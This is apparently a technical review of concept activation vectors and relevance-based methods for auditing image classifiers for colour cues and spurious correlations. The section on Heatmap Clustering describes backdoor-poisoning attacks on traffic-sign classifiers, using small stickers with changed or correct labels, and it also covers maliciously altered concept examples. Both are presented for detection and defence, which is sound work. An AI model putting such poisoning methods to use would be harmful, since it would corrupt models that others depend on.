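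The same network and images can give a blue total from 0 to 33 per cent, depending on how the analyst calculates the vector. The weights (−2, 1) correspond to the ink-adjusted detector, for which each colour receives a third of the relevance under the bounded-input rule. The pattern vector corresponds to the simple difference from white, for which blue receives none.

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that several published methods can give the same or nearly the same direction. The pattern vector is the difference between the two group averages. FastCAV, a quicker method, subtracts the average of all examples from the average of the concept examples. With groups of equal size, the result is half the pattern vector, so the two are identical once scaled to length one. Ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, also approaches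 this direction as the penalty grows. The main decision is therefore whether to correct for variation within the groups, as the discriminant does.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) compares the quick method with linear support vector machines, the classifiers that Kim and colleagues used. The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged between 0.81 and 0.90 in seven image classifiers. In the digit example it is 0.89. The test concepts were mostly textures such as stripes, so the agreement for colours may differ. The methods occasionally disagreed badly. In one layer, the support vector machine recognised a concept with 95 per cent accuracy and the quick method with 55 per cent, close to guessing.

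Calculating both vectors and comparing their channel totals is a simple precaution. If blue's share changes a lot between them, the classifier weights probably include a correction of this kind. The comparison requires well-matched groups, because every difference between the group averages enters the pattern vector. If the blue digits had 20 per cent more ink than the white ones, the vector would be (−1, 0.2) instead of (−1, 0). Making the blue digits by tinting copies of the white ones avoids this.

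### The contrast with the negative examples

Even without noise, the direction of a "blue" vector depends on the negative examples, because the vector describes how the blue examples differ from them. The table shows this for a pure blue pixel, assuming a mean-difference vector, the bounded-input rule on a scale from 0 to 1, and a layer that preserves the pixel's colour values.

| Negative examples | Vector (R, G, B) | Red | Green | Blue |
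|---|---|---|---|---|
| White strokes | (−1, −1, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Orange strokes | (−1, −0.5, 1) | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Equal mix of red, green and blue | (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67) | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Average colour of photographs | (−0.485, −0.456, 0.594) | 31.6% | 29.7% | 38.7% |

The last row uses the average values 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, which Schmalwasser and colleagues use to normalise their photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Random photographs are the usual negative examples, so a standard "blue" vector probably resembles this row more than the first one. The vector's totals would then be nearly equal for all three colours, and an analyst who expected the pattern from the coloured digits could wrongly conclude that the vector had missed the colour.

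Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied such effects in *Explaining Explainability* with Elements, a synthetic data set they built for the purpose. Each 256 by 256 pixel image contains four objects, each with its own colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and a network can recognise them accurately only if it represents the individual properties.

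They found that the vectors for red, green and blue pointed partly away from each other, so the "red" vector also stood for "not green" and "not blue". They attribute this to the network, which has learned that an object can have only one colour. But the negative examples alone could produce the same result. Suppose a layer has a separate neuron for each of $k$ equally common colours. The vector for one colour is then its own neuron's direction minus the average over all colours, and the cosine similarity between any two of these vectors is

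$$-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

This is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six, although the neurons are independent of each other. It also fits the finding that the opposition was weaker in a six-colour version of Elements.

Negative examples can also make the vectors for opposite concepts similar. In a network for recognising melanoma, Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", using images without vascular structures as the negative set for both. The two vectors had a similarity of 0.11, while the similarity of the "regular" vector to every other concept was zero or negative. The researchers suspect that the shared negatives caused this and decided not to interpret the results. The same would happen with the tints of the coloured digits. With white digits as negatives, the mean-difference vectors for blue and orange have a similarity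 of 0.32, because both partly mean "not white". With an equal mix of white, blue and orange digits as negatives, the similarity is −0.66.

Schnoor and colleagues trained a "blue" vector for a network on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs from the grey-patch test, using random noise as the negative examples. Noise differs from almost any picture in texture as well as colour, so a classifier could separate the positive examples from the noise without detecting blue. Its high accuracy would therefore not be evidence that the vector represents a colour.

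The negative examples should differ from the positive ones only in the colour contrast being studied. White copies of the same digits are the best negatives for explaining a blue tint on white digits, while orange copies should be used to find out what distinguishes blue from orange. A report of channel totals should also name the negative set, because the totals for a colour depend on it.

### Colour as a legitimate feature

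A vector can represent a colour well without revealing a fault in the model. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts red, yellow, blue and green on GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Of the four, red was the most important for ladybirds and fire engines, and blue influenced the score for police vans. Both FastCAV and support vector machines gave these results.

Most ladybirds are red, so a classifier that uses red to recognise them is not necessarily a Clever Hans predictor, though it could still fail on a yellow ladybird. Neither the TCAV score nor the vector distinguishes this classifier from one that recognises zeros by a blue tint, because the two differ in how the colour relates to the task.

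The mean-difference vector for pure red, computed against random photographs, is about (0.515, −0.456, −0.406). For a pure red pixel, the bounded-input rule would then give red 37 per cent of the relevance, green 33 per cent and blue 29 per cent, so the absence of green and blue together counts for more than the presence of red. An analyst can check what the score depends on by recolouring the ladybirds and comparing the totals with those of the originals.

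### Colours that occur with a shape

If a colour and a shape often occur together in the training data, a network may represent them by similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and tested it with three versions of Elements. In the original, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could have other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

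The "red" and "triangle" vectors had no positive similarity in the original version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated versions of the same vector. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the training data required the network to distinguish the two properties.

The second version is most similar to the coloured digits, where only zeros are blue but most zeros are white. In this version, red had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the class's definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red and that the similarity between the vectors caused the high score. The perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but red could still have added to the score of triangles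 that it would have recognised anyway. Images of red striped squares, which this version of the data excludes, would be a better test.

Entanglement could affect the total relevance in each colour channel even if the network ignores colour. A "blue" vector that partly encodes "zero" also responds to the shape of white zeros, whose strokes have equal red, green and blue values. Part of the relevance would then come from the digit's outline, which would make differences between the colours harder to see.

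Taking both groups from the same class, as Anders and colleagues did, removes most of this problem. An analyst can also test the vector on digits of other classes. If it represents the tint, the concept score should be high for blue sevens and low for white ones. Another check is to calculate vectors for the shapes and look for unexpected similarities with the colour vector.

### Differences between layers

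A colour may be easy to detect in every layer and still correspond to a different concept in each. Nicolson and colleagues define two vectors as consistent if adding them has the same effect on the network. If $f$ is the part of the network between two layers, this requires

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every activation $a$ of the lower layer, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the concept's vectors in the lower and the higher layer.

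A single neuron can violate this condition. Suppose a neuron in the higher layer computes $\max(0, a - 0.5)$. Adding 0.4 to $a$ raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9 when $a$ is 1 but leaves it at 0 when $a$ is 0, so no fixed step in the higher layer matches both results. The researchers prove that consistent vectors exist only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with each step of $v_1$, which is unlikely in a trained network.

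They also measured how often TCAV scores from different layers agree on whether a concept raises or lowers a class score. The measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for an ImageNet classifier, so most results were stable. But it was 0.5 or lower for 23 per cent of concept and class pairs in Elements and 14 per cent in ImageNet. The ImageNet concepts were textures and objects, and the Elements average covers shapes and textures as well as colours, so neither average is for colours alone.

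The accuracy of the linear classifiers doesn't help choose between layers that give conflicting results. In the melanoma network, the concept "ruler" seemed to raise the score for melanoma in one layer and lower it in another, although the accuracies of the two classifiers differed by less than one percentage point.

An analyst should therefore calculate the vector in several layers. Vectors from different layers belong to different spaces, but their relevance always ends at the same red, green and blue values, so channel totals make the results easier to compare. If the colours rank the same in every layer, the ranking is less likely to depend on the choice of layer. For the coloured digits, the pattern was clearer in layer 0 than in layer 1, which is a reason for caution about layer 1.

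### Position in the image

The vector also depends on where the colour appears in the examples. A convolutional layer has one activation for each feature map at each position, and a standard CAV has a separate weight for every one of them. To see which positions matter, Nicolson and colleagues calculate

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_k v_{ijk}^2},$$

where $v_{ijk}$ is the vector's weight for feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$.

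For examples with red objects anywhere in the image, these values were nearly uniform on average. When all the red objects were on the left, the vector had large weights on the left and weights close to zero elsewhere. Such a vector represents "red on the left", so its concept score would hardly respond to a red object on the right, and the relevance of that object would be close to zero in all three colour channels.

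MNIST digits are centred, so a vector derived from coloured digits may have little weight near the edges. It could detect blue digits accurately but miss a small blue mark in a corner. A map of $S_{ij}$ would show this before the analyst calculates any totals.

Flipping or shifting the examples at random can reduce the vector's dependence on position. In the melanoma network, random flips improved the accuracy of the vector for dark borders, but its weights remained uneven, so the network itself probably represents the borders differently on different sides. Another option, which Delzer and Bender describe, is to replace each feature map with its average or maximum before calculating the vector. The vector then has only one weight per feature map, so it can't depend on position. This suits a tint that may appear anywhere, but not an artefact with a fixed location.

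### Random examples and repeated training

When the negatives are random images, each new sample gives a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that for several types of classifier the variance of the vector falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on image, text and tabular data and on models that combine images with text, using 10 to 300 random examples and calculating 50 vectors for each sample size.

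The result assumes that the concept examples stay the same. Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the mean-difference vector when both groups are random samples:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2},$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $n_1$ are the covariance and number of the negative examples, and $\Sigma_2$ and $n_2$ are those of the concept examples. More negatives reduce only the first term. Suppose the variances of all activations add up to 4 in each group, and the true vector has a length of 1. With 50 examples in each group, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.08 + 0.08} = 0.4$. With 5,000 negatives it is still about 0.28, because the 50 blue examples are now the main source of error. White copies of the blue images would help more, since differences in shape and thickness cancel within each pair.

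Schmalwasser and colleagues computed each concept's vector repeatedly, using the same 60 example images but 60 new random images each time, and measured how similar the vectors were. The average similarity ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV, depending on the network, and from 0.22 to 0.45 for support vector machines. A vector from a single support vector machine is therefore weak evidence of a concept's direction. FastCAV is more stable partly because the average of the concept images never changes, so any peculiarity of those images affects every vector.

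TCAV scores can keep varying even when the vector has settled. They count only the sign of each image's sensitivity, and a tiny change in the vector can reverse that sign when the sensitivity is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend different ways to stabilise the vector and the score. For the vector, they recommend using the difference between group averages and as many random examples as possible. For the score, they recommend averaging over many runs with moderately sized samples, because the variance of that average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

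Signed channel totals should behave more like the vector than like the TCAV score. If the plain rule applies to the concept classifier, each total for a given image is a weighted sum of the vector's components, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. When two totals are close, such as 35 per cent of the relevance for red and 34 per cent for green, a small change in the vector can reverse their order. The remedy is to repeat the training with new samples and report the spread of the totals along with their average.

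Random concepts provide a baseline for these totals. Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 vectors for each concept and compared their TCAV scores with those of vectors trained on two groups of random images. To test colour shares the same way, an analyst could mix the blue and white digits, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and calculate the vector and its totals for each split. If the random vectors also gave blue the smallest share, the network's lower layers or the brightness of the digits could explain the ranking without the tint.

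### Altered concept examples

Repeated sampling doesn't protect against concept examples that someone has changed on purpose. Small pixel changes that a person wouldn't notice can cause large changes in a network's activations. The mean-difference vector moves by the average change in the concept examples, so a few altered images may be enough to distort it. For example, if one of ten blue digits has an activation that is 10 units too high, the vector's component for that neuron rises by 1. The vector could still separate the two groups perfectly, and LRP would correctly explain a concept score that no longer measures "blue".

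Schnoor and colleagues produced misleading TCAV scores for selected CIFAR-10 classes by searching directly for vectors that push the classes' sensitivities towards positive or negative values. This is a worst case, because the attack sets the vector in the hidden layer directly. An attacker who can only supply images would have to find ones that produce such a vector.

There is little opportunity for this kind of attack if the analyst makes the tinted copies from trusted images. If the examples come from elsewhere, the analyst can leave out one image at a time and recalculate the vector. A large change identifies an image with unusual influence. Leaving out one image makes little difference when many have been altered in the same way, so the analyst should also compare the vector with one from an independent set of examples.

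## From channel relevance to a diagnosis of poisoned or biased data

Suppose an auditor suspects that a blue tint has poisoned the training images of zeros by acting as a spurious cue. The auditor trains a concept vector on tinted and white zeros and finds that most of the concept's relevance goes to the red and green channels, as expected for a blue tint on white strokes. This doesn't yet show that the classifier is biased, because that conclusion depends on four premises.

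| Premise | Evidence needed | What channel totals contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The concept vector captures the tint | High concept scores for tinted images of any class, low scores for their white copies | Moderate support if they fit the tint, a warning if they don't |
| Relevance shows which colour values the concept score depends on | Changes in the concept score when one colour channel changes at a time | Nothing, because the totals presuppose it |
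| The class score depends on the tint | Changes in the class score when the tint is added or removed | Nothing if they explain the concept score, some support if they explain the class score |
| This dependence is a fault | Knowledge of the task and of how the data were collected | Nothing |

### Evidence for each premise

How strongly the totals support the concept vector depends on how often other vectors would give the same ranking. Suppose the auditor is 60 per cent confident that the vector captures the tint, and that such a vector gives blue the smallest share nine times out of ten. If a vector for something else does so one time in three, finding that blue has the smallest share raises the auditor's confidence to

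$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.33} \approx 0.80 .$$

But if random vectors in the same layer give this ranking 70 per cent of the time, confidence rises only to 66 per cent. The auditor therefore needs totals for random vectors before treating the ranking as strong evidence.

Whether relevance reflects the colour values that matter to the concept score depends on the propagation rule and the input encoding, so an auditor can't check this by making more relevance maps with the same settings. The auditor has to change the pixels and observe the score.

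The dependence of the class score also calls for an intervention. Anders and colleagues define the sensitivity of a model $f$ to an artefact as

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} \big\| f(h(x)) - f(x) \big\| ,$$

where $X^-$ is a set of clean images and $h$ is a function that adds the artefact. For a tint, $h$ can simply recolour the digit. The formula measures the size of the change but not its direction, so an auditor should also record whether the tint raises the score of the suspected class.

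A case from Achtibat and colleagues shows why relevance alone is not enough to diagnose poisoned or biased data. In a photograph of a safe, a standard image classifier assigned high relevance to a watermark across the middle. The researchers set the 20 feature maps with the most relevance in that region to zero, one after another. These maps had helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, since other features also supported the correct class.

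The same investigation shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a fault. One of these feature maps responded to watermarks in several classes, including whistles, mops and screws. It also had a legitimate use, helping the network recognise the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. Removing the feature map would therefore correct some classes but could harm others.

### Validation and discovery

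Investigators cannot start with the concept predictor, because training its vector requires labelled examples of a suspected artefact that someone has already noticed. Anders and colleagues exclude concept-based methods from the search stage of their procedure for this reason.

A concept vector trained on a few examples can help find more of the same kind. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) rank all images by the score $v \cdot a$, where $v$ is the vector and $a$ the activations. After people inspect the highest-ranking images and correct their labels, the analyst retrains the vector. The researchers applied this to rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays. The examples they show from the top 1 per cent of images labelled as free of these artefacts did contain them. Concept vectors generally separated images with and without an artefact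 better than the best single neuron.

This procedure finds more images with a feature that is already under suspicion, but it doesn't identify other suspicious features. For example, a vector for blue tints may retrieve a thousand blue images without drawing attention to a ruler.

Looking through heatmaps one by one isn't a dependable way to discover artefacts either. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image, and asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP and example images, participants were right in 89.1 per cent of cases where it had and 72.6 per cent where it had not. With integrated gradients, the figures were 53.7 and 49.7 per cent, close to guessing, yet these participants were the most confident. All participants knew which artefact to look for, whereas someone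 searching for an unknown cue would not.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for groups of images that a network classifies in different ways. The analyst computes a relevance map for every image of a class and measures how similar the maps are. With maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, a common measure is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

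where $\sigma$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The method keeps only the similarities between each map and its nearest neighbours, which turns the collection into a network of linked images.

The next step uses the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. If the images fall into two groups with no links between them, $L$ has two eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and their entries are constant within each group. With a few weak links, this is still approximately true. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues therefore give each image a few coordinates that make the groups easy to separate. A clustering algorithm or a two-dimensional plot then shows the groups, and a person examines the images to find what those in each group have in common.

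For data sets with many classes, Anders and colleagues added a score that ranks classes by how clearly their clusters separate. Classes with high scores are worth inspecting, but a low score doesn't rule out poisoned or biased data, because a cue present in nearly every image of a class produces no separate cluster.

SpRAy could keep the colour channels separate, but most published uses of it don't. Pahde and colleagues sum relevance over the colour channels before they compare input maps. As in an ordinary heatmap, this can remove the difference an auditor is looking for. Keeping the three values separate would preserve it, but the map would be three times as large.

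SpRAy can also use relevance from a hidden layer, which has no colour channels but may have feature maps that respond to colour. Pahde and colleagues compared input relevance with hidden-layer relevance in a melanoma classifier. Input relevance grouped images with the black circle that some microscopes leave around the picture, which always appears in the same place. Images with rulers were scattered, because a ruler can lie anywhere. Hidden-layer relevance formed clusters for both artefacts.

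They also clustered feature maps instead of images, placing maps close together if they were relevant for the same images. One group that stood out responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint. They had found a possible colour cue, but they identified the colour by looking at example images rather than from channel totals. An auditor could start CRP from the bluish group and add up its relevance separately for red, green and blue.

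Strong cues were sometimes harder to find than weak ones. An artificial timestamp in images of the digestive tract did not clearly stand out as an unusual feature, because it dominated the network's normal behaviour. Artificially brightened chest X-rays were not clearly visible among the clusters of feature maps either, although SpRAy detected them easily when it clustered images. An auditor should therefore try several versions and inspect the largest clusters as well as the outliers.

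Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy could label images when they knew the cue but did not give it to the method. In most of their data sets, 98 per cent of the images in at least one class shared the same version of the cue, and only ten had the other. They took relevance from hidden layers, so the test did not directly involve the colour channels.

The method worked almost perfectly for synthetic squares on bright or dark backgrounds. It failed for photographs of blond and dark-haired people in which the cue was gender. Its results on tissue images were in between. The task there was to recognise cancer in images from two hospitals, one set with a pink cast and the other with a purple one. In one version, half of the healthy images came from each hospital. SpRAy divided these healthy images into two groups that were 71.3 and 64.5 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

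In another version, where nearly all healthy images came from one hospital and nearly all cancer images from the other, Delzer and Bender found no usable groups among the healthy images. A few of these had a black bar across part of the picture, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of by the colour cast. Automatic clustering rarely gave usable labels for any data set, so they drew most clusters by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue would have found the same groups.

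### Heatmap Clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) use relevance maps to separate backdoor-poisoned images from clean ones within a class. They assume that the defender already knows which class is suspicious.

They tested the method on photographs of German traffic signs. In the standard attack, they put a 3-by-3-pixel yellow-green sticker on signs for a speed limit of 50 and relabelled them as 80. In a second attack, they left the labels correct. They slightly distorted images of the target class to make the sign itself less useful for training, then added the sticker so that the network would learn that instead.

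Heatmap Clustering computes an LRP map for each image and keeps the pixels that account for 99 per cent of the relevance. It then compares the maps using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which depends on how the relevance is arranged but not on where in the image it lies. Two images' maps can therefore count as similar even if their stickers are in different places. Finally, $k$-means clustering divides the class into two groups, one of which should contain the poisoned images.

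The table shows the results for different shares of poisoned images in the attacked class.

| Poisoned share | Changed labels: poisoned images found | Changed labels: clean images kept | Correct labels: poisoned images found | Correct labels: clean images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 99.9% | 96.3% | 100% |
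| 2% | 0% | 53.9% | 100% | 54.4% |

The method was usually better than clustering the network's activations. When labels were changed and 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, activation clustering found only 20.7 per cent of the poisoned images.

When 2 per cent of the images in a class were poisoned, Heatmap Clustering failed in both attacks. It apparently split the clean images roughly in half, and the poisoned ones happened to fall in the half it kept in the standard attack and in the half it discarded in the attack with correct labels. In a class of 1,000 images, the apparent success with correct labels would mean discarding about 447 clean images along with 20 poisoned ones. The standard attack still worked every time at this level, so a backdoor can be fully effective and yet too rare for the method to find.

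The method also found fewer poisoned images when the stickers were fainter. Schulth and colleagues poisoned a third of the class, kept the labels correct, and changed pixel values by 128, 64 or 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The method found 99.1, 74.1 and 58.5 per cent of the poisoned images respectively. Activation clustering found more of the images with the two fainter stickers (90.4 and 74.3 per cent) but also flagged more clean images.

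The paper describes its heatmaps as sums over the colour channels, so the comparison doesn't consider the sticker's yellow-green colour separately. Training also included random colour changes and conversions to greyscale, so the network may have learned the sticker's brightness and shape as well as its hue. A small sticker concentrates relevance in one spot, whereas a tint covering a whole digit may produce relevance in the same places as the digit's shape does. We therefore shouldn't expect the same high detection rates for tints.

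### Following a coloured plaster through the network

CRP can link a suspected artefact to both simple colour detectors and more complex features. Skin photographs with colourful plasters are a suitable case. Pahde and colleagues found a separate group of feature maps for plasters in their melanoma classifier.

To test such a network, an auditor could run CRP on a photograph of a mole before and after adding a yellow plaster. If the network uses the plaster and its colour, relevance should rise in a first-layer feature map that responds to yellow and in a later one that responds to colourful plasters. A rise only in the later feature map would not show whether the network had recognised the plaster by its colour, edges or texture.

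Channel totals could add detail, but the pattern to expect from a yellow plaster is not obvious. Suppose the plaster changes skin pixels from (0.9, 0.7, 0.6) to (1, 0.9, 0.2), a difference of +0.1 in red, +0.2 in green and −0.4 in blue. In a linear detector whose weights are proportional to these differences, blue accounts for 76 per cent of the rise in score, green for 19 per cent and red for 5 per cent. The auditor should therefore expect the largest change in the blue channel, although yellow contains little blue.

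### Corrections as evidence

If removing the suspected colour from a network's activations improves its predictions on images where the colour no longer matches the class, the network probably relied on that colour. If the predictions don't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because the labels, the vector or the method could be at fault.

The tissue images show how serious the reliance on a colour cast can be. When each class came almost entirely from one hospital, Delzer and Bender's classifier was 99 per cent accurate on validation images with the same imbalance but only 55.3 per cent accurate on a balanced test set. They compared five corrections:

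- Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a small balanced set.
- Group DRO gives more weight to the combinations of class and hospital with the highest errors.
- P-ClArC removes the concept direction from the activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on the slope of its output along that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's prediction, and adds those whose true class has not changed to the training data.

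The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and hospital when the methods that need hospital labels received correct labels.

| Correction | Cast linked to both classes | Cast linked to cancer only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 63.2% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% |
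| CFKD | 78.7% | 75.4% |

RR-ClArC was the best method in the first version and slightly harmful in the second, so one failed correction would be poor evidence that a network ignores a colour. P-ClArC's gain in the second version shrank from 6.1 to 1.1 percentage points when it used labels from SpRAy instead of the correct ones. CFKD, which doesn't need such labels, had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine data sets. Delzer and Bender used a second network, trained on unbiased data, to judge the altered images, which a human expert would normally do.

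The results also depend on very small samples. In most data sets, each rare combination had eight training images and two validation images, so a single image could change which settings were chosen. Samples this small are realistic for some medical problems, but the methods might rank differently on larger data sets.

Pahde and colleagues corrected networks for artefacts that they had inserted themselves. For brightened chest X-rays, R-ClArC, the selective version of P-ClArC, had an accuracy of 0.81 on clean images and 0.76 when images of all classes were brightened. Ordinary P-ClArC reduced the accuracy on clean images to 0.72. For the black microscope circle, the correction helped, but accuracy with R-ClArC still fell from 0.87 to 0.60 when the circle was added to images of all classes, so much of the dependence on the circle remained.

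### Hard cases

A grey mark changes all three colour channels alike, so channel totals do little to identify it. For a white mark on a black background and a detector with equal weights, the bounded-input rule gives each colour a third of the relevance. It gives the same shares for an ordinary white stroke, and even for a blue tint if the vector also corrects for the amount of ink. A black bar receives no relevance under the plain rule when inputs are scaled from 0 to 1. The location of relevance is more informative than the channel totals. In the traffic-sign experiment, the faint stickers shifted all three colours by the same amount, and Heatmap Clustering found nearly all of the brightest ones.

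A slight hue shift over the whole image has the opposite problem, because it affects particular colours but has no location. Pahde and colleagues say that a mask in the image cannot model such shifts between scanners. Suppose a detector subtracts a tissue image's average red value, 0.70, from its average blue value, 0.80. If a colour cast lowers red by 0.02 everywhere, the detector's output rises by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.12. Under the plain rule, however, red's share of the absolute relevance falls only from 46.7 to 45.9 per cent.

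Such a small change is easy to miss among the natural differences between images. If the average red value varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two groups of eight images has a standard error of 0.025, which is larger than the shift. With 200 images in each group, the standard error falls to 0.005, and the shift becomes clear. Comparing each image with a recoloured copy of itself avoids the problem.

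Colour is sometimes a valid feature of a class. Certain colour patterns in a mole can indicate melanoma, for example, but Pahde and colleagues warn that a network may represent them together with natural differences in skin tone. Both could produce the same channel totals. An auditor can recolour the mole and the surrounding skin separately to find out which one affects the score. Dependence on the skin's colour is probably a fault, but if the mole's colour affects the score, a dermatologist has to decide whether it is a valid sign, because this can't be determined from a relevance map.

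Two artefacts can also change the same colour channels. Suppose a blue plaster in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels lowers red and green by 1 in each of 900 pixels. A bluish cast that lowers both by 0.018 in all 50,176 pixels removes almost the same total, so a detector that adds up the missing red and green could not tell the two artefacts apart. A map would separate them if the plaster stands out from the cast, but not if the vector responds to both. The auditor should test the image with neither artefact, with each one alone and with both. If the effect of both together differs from the sum of their separate effects, the artefacts interact in the network, and correcting for one may change the network's response to the other.

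### An audit procedure

An auditor who suspects a colour cue, or who doesn't yet know what to suspect, could proceed in this order:

1. Compute relevance for the class score of every image, one class at a time. Save the red, green and blue values separately, along with the relevance of several hidden layers.
2. Search for groups with SpRAy, using both input and hidden-layer relevance, and cluster the feature maps as well. For a suspected backdoor with a small trigger, add Heatmap Clustering.
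3. Examine the images in each group with someone who knows the field, including the largest groups. Compare the groups with records of the hospital, camera or scanner, and describe the suspected artefact precisely.
4. Label a small set of images with and without the artefact. Where possible, make pairs by adding the colour to clean images. Train the concept vector, use it to find more examples, correct their labels and train it again.
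5. Calculate the concept's channel totals for the pairs and compare them with totals for random vectors. Record the propagation rules, the input encoding and the negative examples. If the totals don't fit the colour change, return to the previous step.
6. Add the colour to images of all classes, remove it where it already occurs, and measure the change in the class scores. If several artefacts are present, test them separately and together.
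7. Decide for each class whether the dependence is a fault, on the basis of the task and the origin of the data.
8. Correct the data or the network and test it on a set in which the colour is equally common in every class. Then repeat the search, because a strong cue may have hidden a weaker one.

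## Testing channel relevance against known colour use

The audit procedure assumes that channel totals reflect the colour values a score depends on. To test this assumption, researchers need a problem with a known answer, which they can create by designing the images or building the network by hand. Few such tests involve colour, and in those that do, researchers tend to merge red, green and blue before evaluating an explanation.

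### Cells with coloured borders

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated images of simple cells in ten classes, one of which contains no cell. Three classes differ only in the main colour of a rectangular border. They also generated a reference map for each image, with a value of 0.9 for the features that distinguish the class, 0.4 for the rest of the cell and 0 for the background.

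The researchers trained three standard image classifiers, which reached accuracies of 95 to 99 per cent, and applied eight explanation methods. They did not test LRP, and the most similar method they used was gradient times input, which gives the same result as LRP's epsilon rule in networks whose only non-linear step is replacing negative values with zero.

The methods disagreed about a cell whose border was red, roughly (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Saliency, which uses only the slope of the score, gave positive values in all three colour channels. One likely reason is that saliency maps usually show the size of the slope without its sign. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines slopes at the pixels with a coarser map from a deep layer, gave negative values to green and blue, as if those colours counted against a red border. Gradient times input also responded differently to the three colours in one network,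 but its quality varied so much that Tjoa and Guan hesitate to recommend any method for detecting colour.

The researchers then added up the three values at each pixel to compare the maps with the reference. This let the negative values for green and blue offset the positive ones for red, which they suspect lowered Guided Grad-CAM's score.

Visual inspection of a few example images shows that the methods can differ by colour channel. The reference map can't be used to determine which method is right, because it has only one value per pixel.

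### Questions about an object's colour

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests LRP on a network that answers written questions about computer-generated images. Each image shows three to ten geometric objects on a grey surface. The objects come in eight colours, and some questions ask for the colour of a particular object. Because a program generated the images and the questions, the researchers know which pixels belong to the object a question asks about.

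They used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls on the object:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in O} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p},$$

where $O$ is the set of the object's pixels and $R_p$ combines the relevance of the three colours at pixel $p$ into one positive number. For rank accuracy, one takes as many of the most relevant pixels as the object has and calculates the share of them that lie on it. The table gives the averages for correctly answered questions about a single object.

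| Questions | Measure | LRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Mass accuracy | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Colour only | Rank accuracy | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Any property | Mass accuracy | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Any property | Rank accuracy | 0.72 | 0.53 |

On average, the target object covers 428 of the 2,654 pixels occupied by objects. A method that highlighted all objects evenly would have a mass accuracy of about 0.16, so LRP clearly picks out the right one. Samek helped develop LRP, but the data and code are public.

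The colour questions also address the objection that a network might recognise an object's shape partly from its shadow, which lies outside the object, so an explanation that correctly marked the shadow would lose points. An object's colour is visible only on the object. The results barely changed for these questions, which suggests that the network relies mostly on the object whatever the question is.

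However, mass accuracy and rank accuracy both assess only where in the image relevance falls. LRP scored best on mass accuracy when the researchers summed the squared relevance of the three colours, and on rank accuracy when they used the largest of the three values. Swapping the red and blue values changes neither the sum nor the maximum, so an explanation that confused red with blue at every pixel would still score 0.87.

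Squaring also inflates the scores of concentrated maps. If 100 object pixels have a relevance of 3 each and 900 other pixels have 1 each, the object has 25 per cent of the relevance but 50 per cent of the squared relevance.

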